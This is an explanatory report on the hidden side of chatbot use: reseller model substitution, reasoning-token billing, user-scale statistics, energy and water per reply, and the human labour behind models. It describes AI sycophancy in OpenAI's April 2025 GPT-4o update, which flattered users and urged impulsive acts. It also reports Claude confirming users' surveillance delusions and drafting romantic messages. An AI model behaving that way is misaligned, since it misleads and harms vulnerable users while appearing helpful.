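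Services that resell access to AI models do need checking. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that a failed check gives reason to suspect, but does not prove, that a reseller substituted a different model, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services. The findings are not evidence about what Google or OpenAI serve to their own customers.

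### Checking the bill for hidden reasoning

Reasoning tokens are even harder to audit, because the customer pays for text that nobody outside the company can count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* proposes estimating how much reasoning a question and its answer should have needed, then flagging bills that differ greatly from the estimate. But the same answer can follow from a short or a long chain of reasoning, so the auditor has to accept a wide range of token counts. Disclosing the full reasoning would narrow that range but not eliminate it, because the same sentence can be split into tokens in more than one way.

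Hoque and colleagues examined three auditing methods and concluded that none can guarantee an honest bill as long as the evidence comes from the provider. They show what a dishonest company could do but do not report that any has done it. They suggest using secure hardware that certifies what it ran, having an independent party rerun the request, or requiring a cryptographic proof of the computation. Such proofs are far from everyday use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that needs several minutes to produce one for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

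## One model in conversation with very many people

Each user sees only their own conversation, but providers run the same model for very many people simultaneously. A fault too rare for most users to encounter can therefore still affect thousands of people a day, and a change to the model can reach all users at once.

### Counting users and messages

ChatGPT, the largest of these services, passed a billion active users in the summer of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry, said on 2 November that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months. A month later the company told journalists that more than 100 million users were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

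Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* puts Claude at 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, growing at about 640% a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app in October 2025.

These figures are hard to compare. A monthly count includes people who came only once, so Claude's 56 million would probably be lower if Anthropic counted weekly users. Providers generally count accounts, so a person with work and private accounts may count twice, while a family sharing one account counts once. The usage statistics in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover only individual plans, not company subscriptions. People who use a GPT or Claude model inside another firm's product are usually left out of chat user counts. How users are counted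 also matters to regulators, since some laws impose duties on services that reach a certain number of users.

Surveys avoid the problem of accounts but depend on people knowing what they have used. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll of 5,119 US adults, in which 49% had used a chatbot and 24% used one daily.

Message counts are scarcer. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reports that ChatGPT users sent 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, up from about a billion the previous December, and PYMNTS was still quoting the July figure in 2026. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users in July 2025, so they sent at most five prompts each per day on average. At five each, 1.2 billion users would send six billion a day. This extrapolation could be low, since OpenAI found that people use ChatGPT more often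 over time.

### From a rate to a number of people

The arithmetic for a rare event takes one line:

expected cases = number of users × rate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users send messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so that rate implies roughly 560,000 people a week. People still overlook this scale because 0.07% sounds like almost nothing.

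| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The figures in the last column depend on the October 2025 rates still holding, and OpenAI warned that those rates might change materially as its methods and users changed. Adding the rows together wouldn't give the total number of people, because someone who shows two kinds of sign is counted in both rows.

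The weekly figure of 560,000 isn't enough to calculate how many people show signs of psychosis in a year. The yearly number could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

The rates describe what users write, not how well the model replies. OpenAI tested replies in more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations and scored its updated GPT-5 model as 92% compliant with its guidelines, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations on which models were likely to fail, so multiplying the remaining 8% by 560,000 would not show how many people ChatGPT answers badly each week. What counts as a bad answer is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

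### Why personal experience is a poor guide

Suppose some kind of harmful reply turns up once in 10,000 conversations. Someone who has ten conversations a day has 3,650 in a year, and the chance of meeting the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,650 ≈ 0.31

So after a year, about 69% of these heavy users could truthfully say they had never seen it, even though a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100,000 cases daily.

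Seeing no faults in a chatbot is weaker evidence that faults are rare than it feels. A statistical rule of thumb is that someone who sees no fault in *n* conversations can be about 95% confident only that the fault rate is below 3/*n*. For someone who has ten conversations a day for a year, that limit is about 1 in 1,200. An official who tries a chatbot for an afternoon and has forty conversations has a 0.4% chance of meeting a one-in-10,000 fault. A developer who tests 1,000 ordinary conversations before a launch has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing that fault even once.

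The formula also assumes that every conversation carries the same risk, but faults cluster in certain kinds of conversation. A programmer who only asks about code may have almost no chance of seeing a chatbot endorse a delusion, however long they use it. Their colleagues probably use it in much the same way, so asking them won't reveal much more.

### When one change reaches everyone

Human advisers make mistakes too, and a large enough group of them could be expected to give just as many bad answers. But their mistakes are less correlated than those of one model talking to the same number of people.

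Imagine a million people with the same question. If each asks a different adviser, and every adviser has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 people get bad advice, and the total will seldom stray from that by more than 200. If all of them ask one adviser who has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still 10,000, but in any actual case either nobody gets bad advice or everybody does. For *N* people, an error rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between any two people's errors, the variance of the total is

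*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With no correlation, the standard deviation in this example is about 100 people. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to nearly 10,000. Language models fall between the two extremes, since people word their questions differently and the model chooses its words partly at random.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, exposed a very large number of people to the same fault within two days. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday the 24th and finished it on Friday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit them all. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users instead of giving them its best answer. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.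 By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. People sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

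Before launch, the new version's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The fault was common, so a larger trial might not have helped. The live comparison measured whether people liked their own conversations, and people often like flattery. A user whose business plan drew lavish praise could not see that weak plans were getting it too. Someone had to compare replies across users, or with those from the week before, to discover this. OpenAI had not publicised the update either, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future,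 to test for sycophancy, and to hold back launches over behaviour problems.

The same central control let OpenAI undo the fault in days. Nobody could retrain half a million human counsellors over a weekend.

### Similar answers to different people

A model tends to give different people much the same answer, though each reply looks as if it was written for the person reading it. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The models varied in size and came from rival families, including GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mixtral. Their 1,250 answers still formed two main groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared training data, similar designs and overlapping methods of tuning models on human ratings.

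The result is striking, but it has no human comparison. Many people would also write that time is a river, so a fairer test would compare the models' answers with those of 1,250 people.

Two experiments from 2024 compared people working with and without a language model. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski had 36 participants come up with ideas using ChatGPT and using another creativity aid. With ChatGPT, people produced more ideas and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike. Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made different writers' essays significantly more alike.

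This second experiment is evidence against blaming the chat format, because the writers' essays converged even though they received suggestions inside a text editor. Tuning seems the more likely cause. But a chat window does hide the answers other users get, whereas readers of a shared document or a page of search results can see what others are getting.

Similarity also makes a second opinion less useful. If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong 1% of the time. If they share all their errors, they are both wrong 10% of the time, and the second opinion adds no evidence to the first.

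### Patterns in 1.5 million conversations

Providers can look across conversations in a way that users can't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

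A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations where this was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. Finally, software grouped descriptions of similar conversations and a model summarised each group, so researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

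Severe potential for distorted beliefs, which includes Claude confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Anthropic gives this rate as about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. At the same rate, their sample would contain about 1,140.

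Those rates are averages across very different uses. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one dimension, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The summaries describe Claude telling users who believed they were being watched that this was "CONFIRMED" or a "SMOKING GUN", often over dozens of exchanges. Others describe Claude writing complete romantic messages for users and telling them how many hours to wait before sending them. Each user saw a conversation about their own life, and only the grouping showed that Claude was using the same emphatic phrases with many people. Some users who believed they had a cosmic mission cited matching answers from other companies' chatbots as further evidence, though agreement between similar models is especially weak evidence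 for such beliefs.

User approval is a poor warning signal. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments, often with regret, but stayed high where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. OpenAI's live comparison in April 2025 had the same weakness, which a company has a commercial reason to overlook if it earns more when people enjoy its product.

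In the rated sample, moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed.

Few people outside the companies can check such results. According to Anthropic, outside researchers can rely either on analyses that the companies publish, often to answer their own questions, or on public datasets that skew toward casual use. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and carried out their own studies of Claude usage data.

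### Errors, baselines and causes

Large numbers of users also magnify measurement errors. If a classifier catches a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the measured rate is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

where *p* is the true rate. When *p* is tiny, the second term can dominate. OpenAI makes this point by comparison with medical tests for rare diseases, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Take its 0.07% for psychosis or mania. If the classifier catches every true case but wrongly flags one user in 2,000, the true rate is about 0.02%, or 160,000 people instead of 560,000. If it raises no false alarms but misses half the true cases, the number is 1.1 million. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives in order to catch enough real cases, but its post gives no error rates that would narrow this range.

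The Claude study has a similar problem. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as a success. Anthropic reports moderate potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 245, about five times the rate of severe potential. If the classifier had rated just a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, they would make up more than half of the cases it rated severe. The screening step lowers the counts instead, because it missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

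Even a perfect count would need a baseline. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously thought about suicide in the past year. That rate can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because everyone surveyed is asked about a whole year, while OpenAI counts only people who typed explicit signs of planning or intent within one week. People in distress may also seek out a chatbot because it is available at night, which would raise the rate among users even if the chatbot helped them.

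The number that matters for blame is the excess:

cases caused = number of users × (rate with the chatbot − rate the same people would have had without it)

If 0.06% of ChatGPT's users would have shown signs of psychosis or mania anyway, the chatbot accounts for 80,000 of the 560,000 cases. If the rate without it would have been 0.08%, the chatbot prevents 80,000 cases. Neither company's data can distinguish these possibilities. Sharma and colleagues come closest, having found users who wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Such remarks, or other signs that users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The researchers consider this a likely lower bound, because people who regret something may never return to the chat to say so.

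A randomised trial could measure the difference directly. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social wellbeing. But a trial of a rare harm would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily reach that number by comparing versions of a model among their own users, though this would show only whether one version does more harm than another. To measure the effect of using a chatbot at all, researchers would have to recruit tens of thousands of people willing to go without one.

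## Electricity, water and human work behind a reply

In August 2025 Google published the first electricity measurements from the machines that serve a large chatbot. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, less than a television uses in nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Other companies have released less data, so many later estimates start from this paper.

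### How Google measured a reply

The team listed every model that serves the Gemini app, including the smaller ones that classify, rank and route prompts. They recorded how much power each machine drew while it ran those models or stood ready to run them, and divided the total by the number of prompts:

energy per prompt = (power × time × PUE, summed over all machines and hours) ÷ number of prompts

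Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and power losses add 9% to the electricity its computers use.

| Part of the system | Wh per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 | 10% |
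| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 | 8% |

Energy estimates should include idle machines because a service that answers within seconds needs spare capacity for busy hours and breakdowns. Many earlier studies measured only a busy chip in a test setup. When Elsworth and colleagues imitated that approach by counting only the accelerators in their most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh.

Google's per-prompt estimates leave out model training, data storage, the user's phone or laptop, and the networks that carry the prompt to Google. They include hardware manufacturing in the carbon figure (0.03 grams per prompt) but not in the energy figure. The carbon figure also credits Google for the clean power it buys, which lowers the 2024 average for the grids it uses from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Without that credit, the same prompt would come to about 0.09 grams.

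Training could matter more than any of these. In *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), the carbon-accounting company Watershed works through the example of a firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Training makes up between 32% and 56% of the firm's AI emissions. The share depends on how many tokens the model will process in its lifetime, which no developer of a leading model discloses. The share is probably smaller for a very popular model, because its training emissions are spread over more replies.

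Sharing also explains why the electricity per reply is so low. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, estimates that this takes about 1.1 joules on a server for a compressed model with 70 billion parameters. If the server is writing replies for 32 people at once, one read serves them all, and each person's share falls to about 0.03 joules. Adolf calculates that a 500-token answer from a smaller model on a powerful Apple desktop could take up to 2 Wh, about six times as much as an average ChatGPT query. Energy per token therefore depends on how many people are using the server at once, as well as on the model and the chip, and the chat window hides those other users. Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) makes the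 same point about companies that run their own AI hardware, which often stands idle for long periods.

### The dispute over five drops

Google calculated the water figure by multiplying the electricity its computers use, about 0.22 Wh without overhead, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average amount of fresh water its data centres take in for cooling and don't return. The result is roughly a quarter of a millilitre.

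Google's estimate of 0.26 ml of water per Gemini query leaves out the water that power stations evaporate. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers put the real figure far higher when they include power stations. Google's paper made the dispute worse by comparing its estimate with older ones of 45 and 50 ml and calling it orders of magnitude lower. The 50 ml estimate came from Li and colleagues, who had counted water at power stations as well as at data centres.

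The critics are right that Google's figure is incomplete, because it omits the water that power stations evaporate. If they evaporate 3 litres for each kilowatt-hour they supply, an illustrative figure that varies a great deal with the type of plant, they would add 0.72 ml to Google's prompt and bring it to about 1 ml, or twenty drops. On this assumption, the omission accounts for only a factor of four in the two-hundredfold gap between Google's figure and that of Li and colleagues. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the electricity estimates, since Li and colleagues studied GPT-3, a much older model.

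An average also doesn't show where the water comes from. Google says new data centres in places short of water will normally use air cooling. Air cooling uses more electricity than water cooling, so it probably raises demand at power stations elsewhere, but a town with a low reservoir would still prefer it.

### Estimates for models that nobody outside can measure

In a June 2025 post that Willison quotes, Sam Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours" and 0.000085 gallons of water. Elsworth and colleagues complain that the post didn't explain what OpenAI had counted or how, which makes the number impossible to compare with others.

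Independent estimates are close to that figure. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* starts from the arithmetic, which is about two operations per token for each parameter in use. If GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters at a time and writes 500 tokens per answer, both of which are guesses, an answer takes 100 trillion operations and roughly 0.3 Wh. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a 2026 Microsoft paper by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh, with half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The paper also finds that well-known public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they ignored how efficiently large services run. Both estimates are calculated rather than measured, but together with Google's measurement they make a few tenths of a watt-hour a believable figure for an ordinary text reply in 2025.

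Much less information is available about the models people use now. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues wrote in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) that companies have become less open about environmental impact as their models have grown. According to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published figures comparing the energy use of its different models.

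Boris Gamazaychikov now runs the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company that released its own comparison, the Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range (CLEER), on 29 September 2026. The group ran more than 20 models that anyone can download on known hardware, in over 2,400 tests covering 425 million tokens, and varied the batch size and other serving conditions. According to the group's *CLEER Dashboard*, the researchers then match each closed model to the open models that perform most like it from the outside, and estimate its energy use from the power curves measured for those open models. Every model gets the same chat or coding workload, which makes the comparison fair per token but doesn't count the extra energy used by models that write longer replies.

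By these estimates, one model can use more than 30 times as much energy as another for the same task. Top-tier models such as Claude Opus use nearly four times as much on average as light ones such as Haiku. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, because the cheaper model used more energy in about one comparison in five. Newer models showed no clear tendency to use less.

The Sustainable AI Group gives these headline ratios without a margin of error, although the R in CLEER stands for "range". The margin is unlikely to be small. Elsworth and colleagues point out that two benchmarks of the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, differed sixfold, at about 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. Matching a closed model to an open one adds another guess. CLEER also depends partly on the companies, because its researchers calibrated it against the few figures that providers have published. For Gemini, which runs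 on chips that outsiders can't meter, they started from Google's measurement and used repeated random simulation to carry the uncertainty through.

By default, the dashboard uses electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.45. These settings give about nine times the electricity-related carbon that Google's own factors would give for the same computation. Users can change both settings. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap that he hopes providers who think CLEER is wrong will prove it with data. CLEER is the best comparison available so far.

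### Coding agents

According to the same company's figures, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session on the same model, and a heavy agent session uses more than 100 times as much. Two users have tried to check figures like these against records of their own work.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged eight weeks with Claude Code for a post that appears as Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He typed 1,138 prompts. They set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, and he estimates the electricity at 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), with a range of 70 to 330. At the rates published for chat prompts, the same 1,138 prompts would have come to about 0.3 kWh. (Claude, which wrote the analysis code, first counted every token twice. Hausfather noticed only because the total looked too high.)

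*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze et al., 2026) examines 42 Claude Code sessions by one engineer over ten weeks. Two energy estimators, applied to nearly a billion tokens, gave 248 kWh and 9.9 kWh.

The two estimators differ in how they count the energy used to process the cached text that an agent rereads at every step, which made up about 95% of the tokens in the engineer's log. EcoLogits, a widely used estimator, counts energy only for the tokens the model writes, which made up 0.36% of the log. Vartziotis and colleagues built the other estimator to count rereading as well, because a model has to process all the stored text again for each new token. The rereading term makes up about 90% of their estimate. They calibrated it on requests of 500 tokens, while a typical request in the log was around 150,000 tokens long, and they say their result is towards the high end of what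 is plausible.

Dividing energy by tokens makes the estimates easier to compare. The table includes a typical session from Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), as Hausfather reports it.

| Record | Tokens | Estimated energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, EcoLogits | 993 million | 9.9 kWh | 10 |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
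| Couch, median session | 592,000 | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, own estimator | 993 million | 248 kWh | 250 |

The two middle rows agree partly because Hausfather and Couch both assume that re-reading a token takes about a tenth of the energy of reading it the first time. They take that ratio from prices, which may reflect factors other than energy. All four rows combine exact token counts with guesses about energy. People who run their own hardware can measure the energy instead. Boettiger, for example, reads the power sensor on every graphics chip in a cluster and assigns the power to whichever model that machine is serving at the time. Anthropic could do the same for Claude but has published no figures.

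Even the engineer's logs were incomplete. When Claude Code hands a task to a second agent, the main log records only that agent's last call. Vartziotis and colleagues found that this understated the token count tenfold, and they had to reconstruct the rest from separate files. Someone who sees only the chat window cannot notice the omission.

They also estimate that starting a fresh session for each task would have cut the total by up to 60%. Users might do this without being asked if they knew that the model processes the whole conversation again for each reply, so showing this in the interface could save electricity.

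### Why the median prompt is a poor guide to the total

If 99 people each send an ordinary prompt that uses 0.24 Wh, and one person starts an agent session that uses 100 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh. The mean is (99 × 0.24 + 100) ÷ 100, or about 1.24 Wh, which is about five times the median. The agent session accounts for 81% of the electricity but doesn't affect the median, which would still be 0.24 Wh if the session used 10,000 Wh.

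Google sensibly chose the median because Elsworth and colleagues wanted a number that describes a typical user. A few prompts with very high token counts, or on models running well below capacity, pull the mean up. But multiplying a median by the number of prompts does not give the total.

Google's median is also a little unusual. Google calculates an average for each model, ranks the models by energy, and reports the average of the model that handles the middle prompt. If 51% of prompts go to a small model, the reported figure is that model's average and excludes the rest. This makes it harder to interpret Google's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Much of the drop must be real, and the paper attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models. But moving the middle prompt onto a smaller model would also lower the figure, even if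 the most demanding prompts used as much electricity as before. CLEER's finding that newer models are not clearly more efficient is compatible with Google's, because CLEER compares models with one another rather than tracking one product over time.

Oviedo and colleagues calculate that if 10% of a service's daily requests were long reasoning queries, its total energy use could more than double.

### From one reply to a data centre

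Altman's 0.34 Wh is supposed to be an average, so it can be multiplied. ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, a month after Altman's post:

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh = 850 megawatt-hours a day

That averages 35 megawatts (MW) over 24 hours. If 1.2 billion users sent six billion messages a day, the average would be 85 MW.

In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced new sites that brought the planned capacity of their Stargate data centres to nearly 7 gigawatts, about 200 times the estimated 35 MW used by ChatGPT's messages in July 2025. Stargate's capacity is a maximum, planned for later years and many more users. The data centres will also be used to train models, run experiments, make images and video, and serve other companies' software. Nobody can check the estimate of 0.34 Wh per message, so it may be too low. But for chat alone to fill 7 gigawatts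 at the July 2025 rate, every message would have to use 67 Wh, which is implausibly high for a recipe request but ordinary for a coding agent. Hausfather's agents used about 3 kWh a day. If ten million people used agents at that rate, they would draw 1.25 gigawatts, some 35 times as much as all of ChatGPT's messages in July 2025.

Most of the planned capacity is for uses that people don't see in their chat window, so a person could know exactly how much electricity, water and human work their own replies require and still not know why companies are building on this scale.

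### The case against worrying about a single reply

Some writers think the public already overestimates the footprint of chatbots. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley supports making AI companies more open, but thinks it is a huge problem that so many people misunderstand the impact of their own use. Estimates of individual use support his view. According to Hausfather, one chat prompt accounts for about 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions. At 0.34 Wh each, 20 prompts a day use about 2.5 kWh a year, while a German household uses 3,000 to 3,500 kWh, according to Adolf. Someone who drives to work would help the climate more by driving less than by giving up chatbots.

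Heavy users of agents have a larger but still modest carbon footprint. Hausfather estimates that a year of his own use emits 370 kg of carbon dioxide, about half the emissions of a return flight from San Francisco to New York and 2% of an average American's annual emissions. He doesn't recommend guilt, and says the source of the electricity matters much more than the number of prompts.

Even if the chat format makes people underestimate the system, they may well overestimate their own share of it. Some designers propose labelling each reply with the energy it used. Such labels could correct people's estimates of their own share but make them underestimate the whole system even more, because a figure as small as 0.3 Wh could make data centres seem not worth thinking about.

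Totals and local effects are more useful for policy than figures per reply. Kogod School of Business' *Our Approach to Learning* recommends looking at the overall footprint alongside the figure per use, and an official deciding on a power line or a water permit needs the overall footprint. According to forecasts that Watershed cites, data centres used about 5% of US electricity in 2025 and will use between 9% and 17% by 2030. These figures cover everything data centres do, including streaming and cloud storage, and AI is a growing part of the total. Roughly 30% of planned US data centre capacity is to have its own power generation, nearly three quarters of it from natural gas. Carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour vary more than fivefold between US regions. The increase in bills for families in Ohio and Maryland did not come from their own prompts. The EU already asks larger data centres to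 report their energy use by site, which is closer to what officials need for these decisions than an average per reply.

### The people who teach and check the models

Human work isn't metered as electricity is, and the evidence about it is much thinner. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), Star and the sociologist Anselm Strauss argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because visibility depends on who is looking and what they count as work. An employer sees a clean house but doesn't notice the servant who cleaned it. Hospital managers see the nurse but overlook much of what the nurse does. Managers who see only statistics may lose sight of both the worker and the work. A chatbot user is in the same position as the employer, and a regulator reading test scores is often in the same position as the managers who see only statistics. Star and Strauss also warn that making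 work visible can hurt the people who do it, for instance by giving managers a new way to monitor them.

*Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), an essay and large diagram by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, begins with someone telling an Amazon Echo to turn on the hall lights. It traces what that command depends on, from lithium under a Bolivian salt flat through smelters, component factories, container ships and data centres to the people who label training data, and it follows old devices to the dump. The diagram also shows the user as a customer who supplies free training data.

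"Anatomy of an AI System" is probably the most ambitious attempt to expose the infrastructure behind a voice assistant. It doesn't estimate the resources one command uses, and perhaps nobody could, since the mines and ships involved also serve thousands of other products. Crawford and Joler included so much that they could only list it, whereas Google kept its analysis narrow enough to measure what it included.

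In 2019 Bloomberg added detail to one part of their map. It reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to and transcribe recordings from Echo owners' homes, and that some of them reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a shift.

Chatbots need at least three kinds of human work. Labellers write or sort examples for training, including examples of abuse that a model should learn to refuse. Raters compare or score replies, and developers use these ratings to tune the model. Reviewers read a sample of real conversations to look for faults. Nearly all of this work happens before or after a conversation, so usually no one is reading a user's question while the model answers it.

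In the best-known investigation of data labelling, TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had taken home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. Their employer, Sama, was a contractor for OpenAI, which had agreed to pay it $12.50 an hour.

Later reports found poor conditions in rich countries as well. In September 2025 the Guardian described American raters who worked on Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. A team of 25 specialists had grown to almost 2,000 in about two years. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for specialists. Some raters said their time for a task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15. Google replied that the raters work for its suppliers, and that their ratings are one of many measures and don't directly affect its models. The same month WIRED reported that more than 200 of these contractors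 had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions.

A 2025 survey by the Alphabet Workers Union and the non-profit TechEquity covered 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The results show that low pay isn't confined to poorer countries, but they can't be assumed to represent the average data worker, because a union survey may well attract people with complaints.

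Human review also creates a privacy problem for users, because a chat window looks private and a notice elsewhere on the site does little to change that impression. Google tells Gemini users in its privacy notice that people read some of their conversations. In August 2025, contractors who had reviewed chats with Meta's AI told Business Insider that they often saw names, phone numbers and other personal details. Meta said it had strict rules about who could see such data.

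Nobody knows how many people do the work behind a chatbot's replies. Providers hire through contractors, who hire through other contractors, and many workers sign agreements not to name the client. The World Bank's 2023 estimate of online gig workers is wide, from 154 to 435 million, and also includes designers, translators and programmers.

A per-reply figure would be as misleading for human work as it is for electricity. If 2,000 raters work 40 hours a week for a service that answers a billion messages a day, each message accounts for about four hundredths of a second of their time. That figure is correct, but it leaves out what the raters earn per hour and whether they will have a job next month, which matter more to them and to a labour inspector.

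### When the AI was a person

Some companies have hidden human work by selling it as AI. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million for the app, which was supposed to complete online purchases by itself. According to the indictment, contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero.

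This can be distinguished from ordinary data work by whether the service would keep answering requests if the workers stopped. Claude or Gemini would, though later versions might be worse, but if the prosecutors are right, Nate would have stopped working. Chat users have some evidence that software is writing the replies, because no person could write a page about heat pumps in five seconds. Users of a slow service that handles purchases or phone calls don't have that evidence.

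Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops use both an AI model and human reviewers. Cameras and sensors record what customers take, so customers can leave without going to a till. The Information reported in 2024 that staff in India had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this, saying that its reviewers mostly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. Customers had no way to tell how often the system relied on human review.

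## What users believe about AI, and how far the chat format causes it

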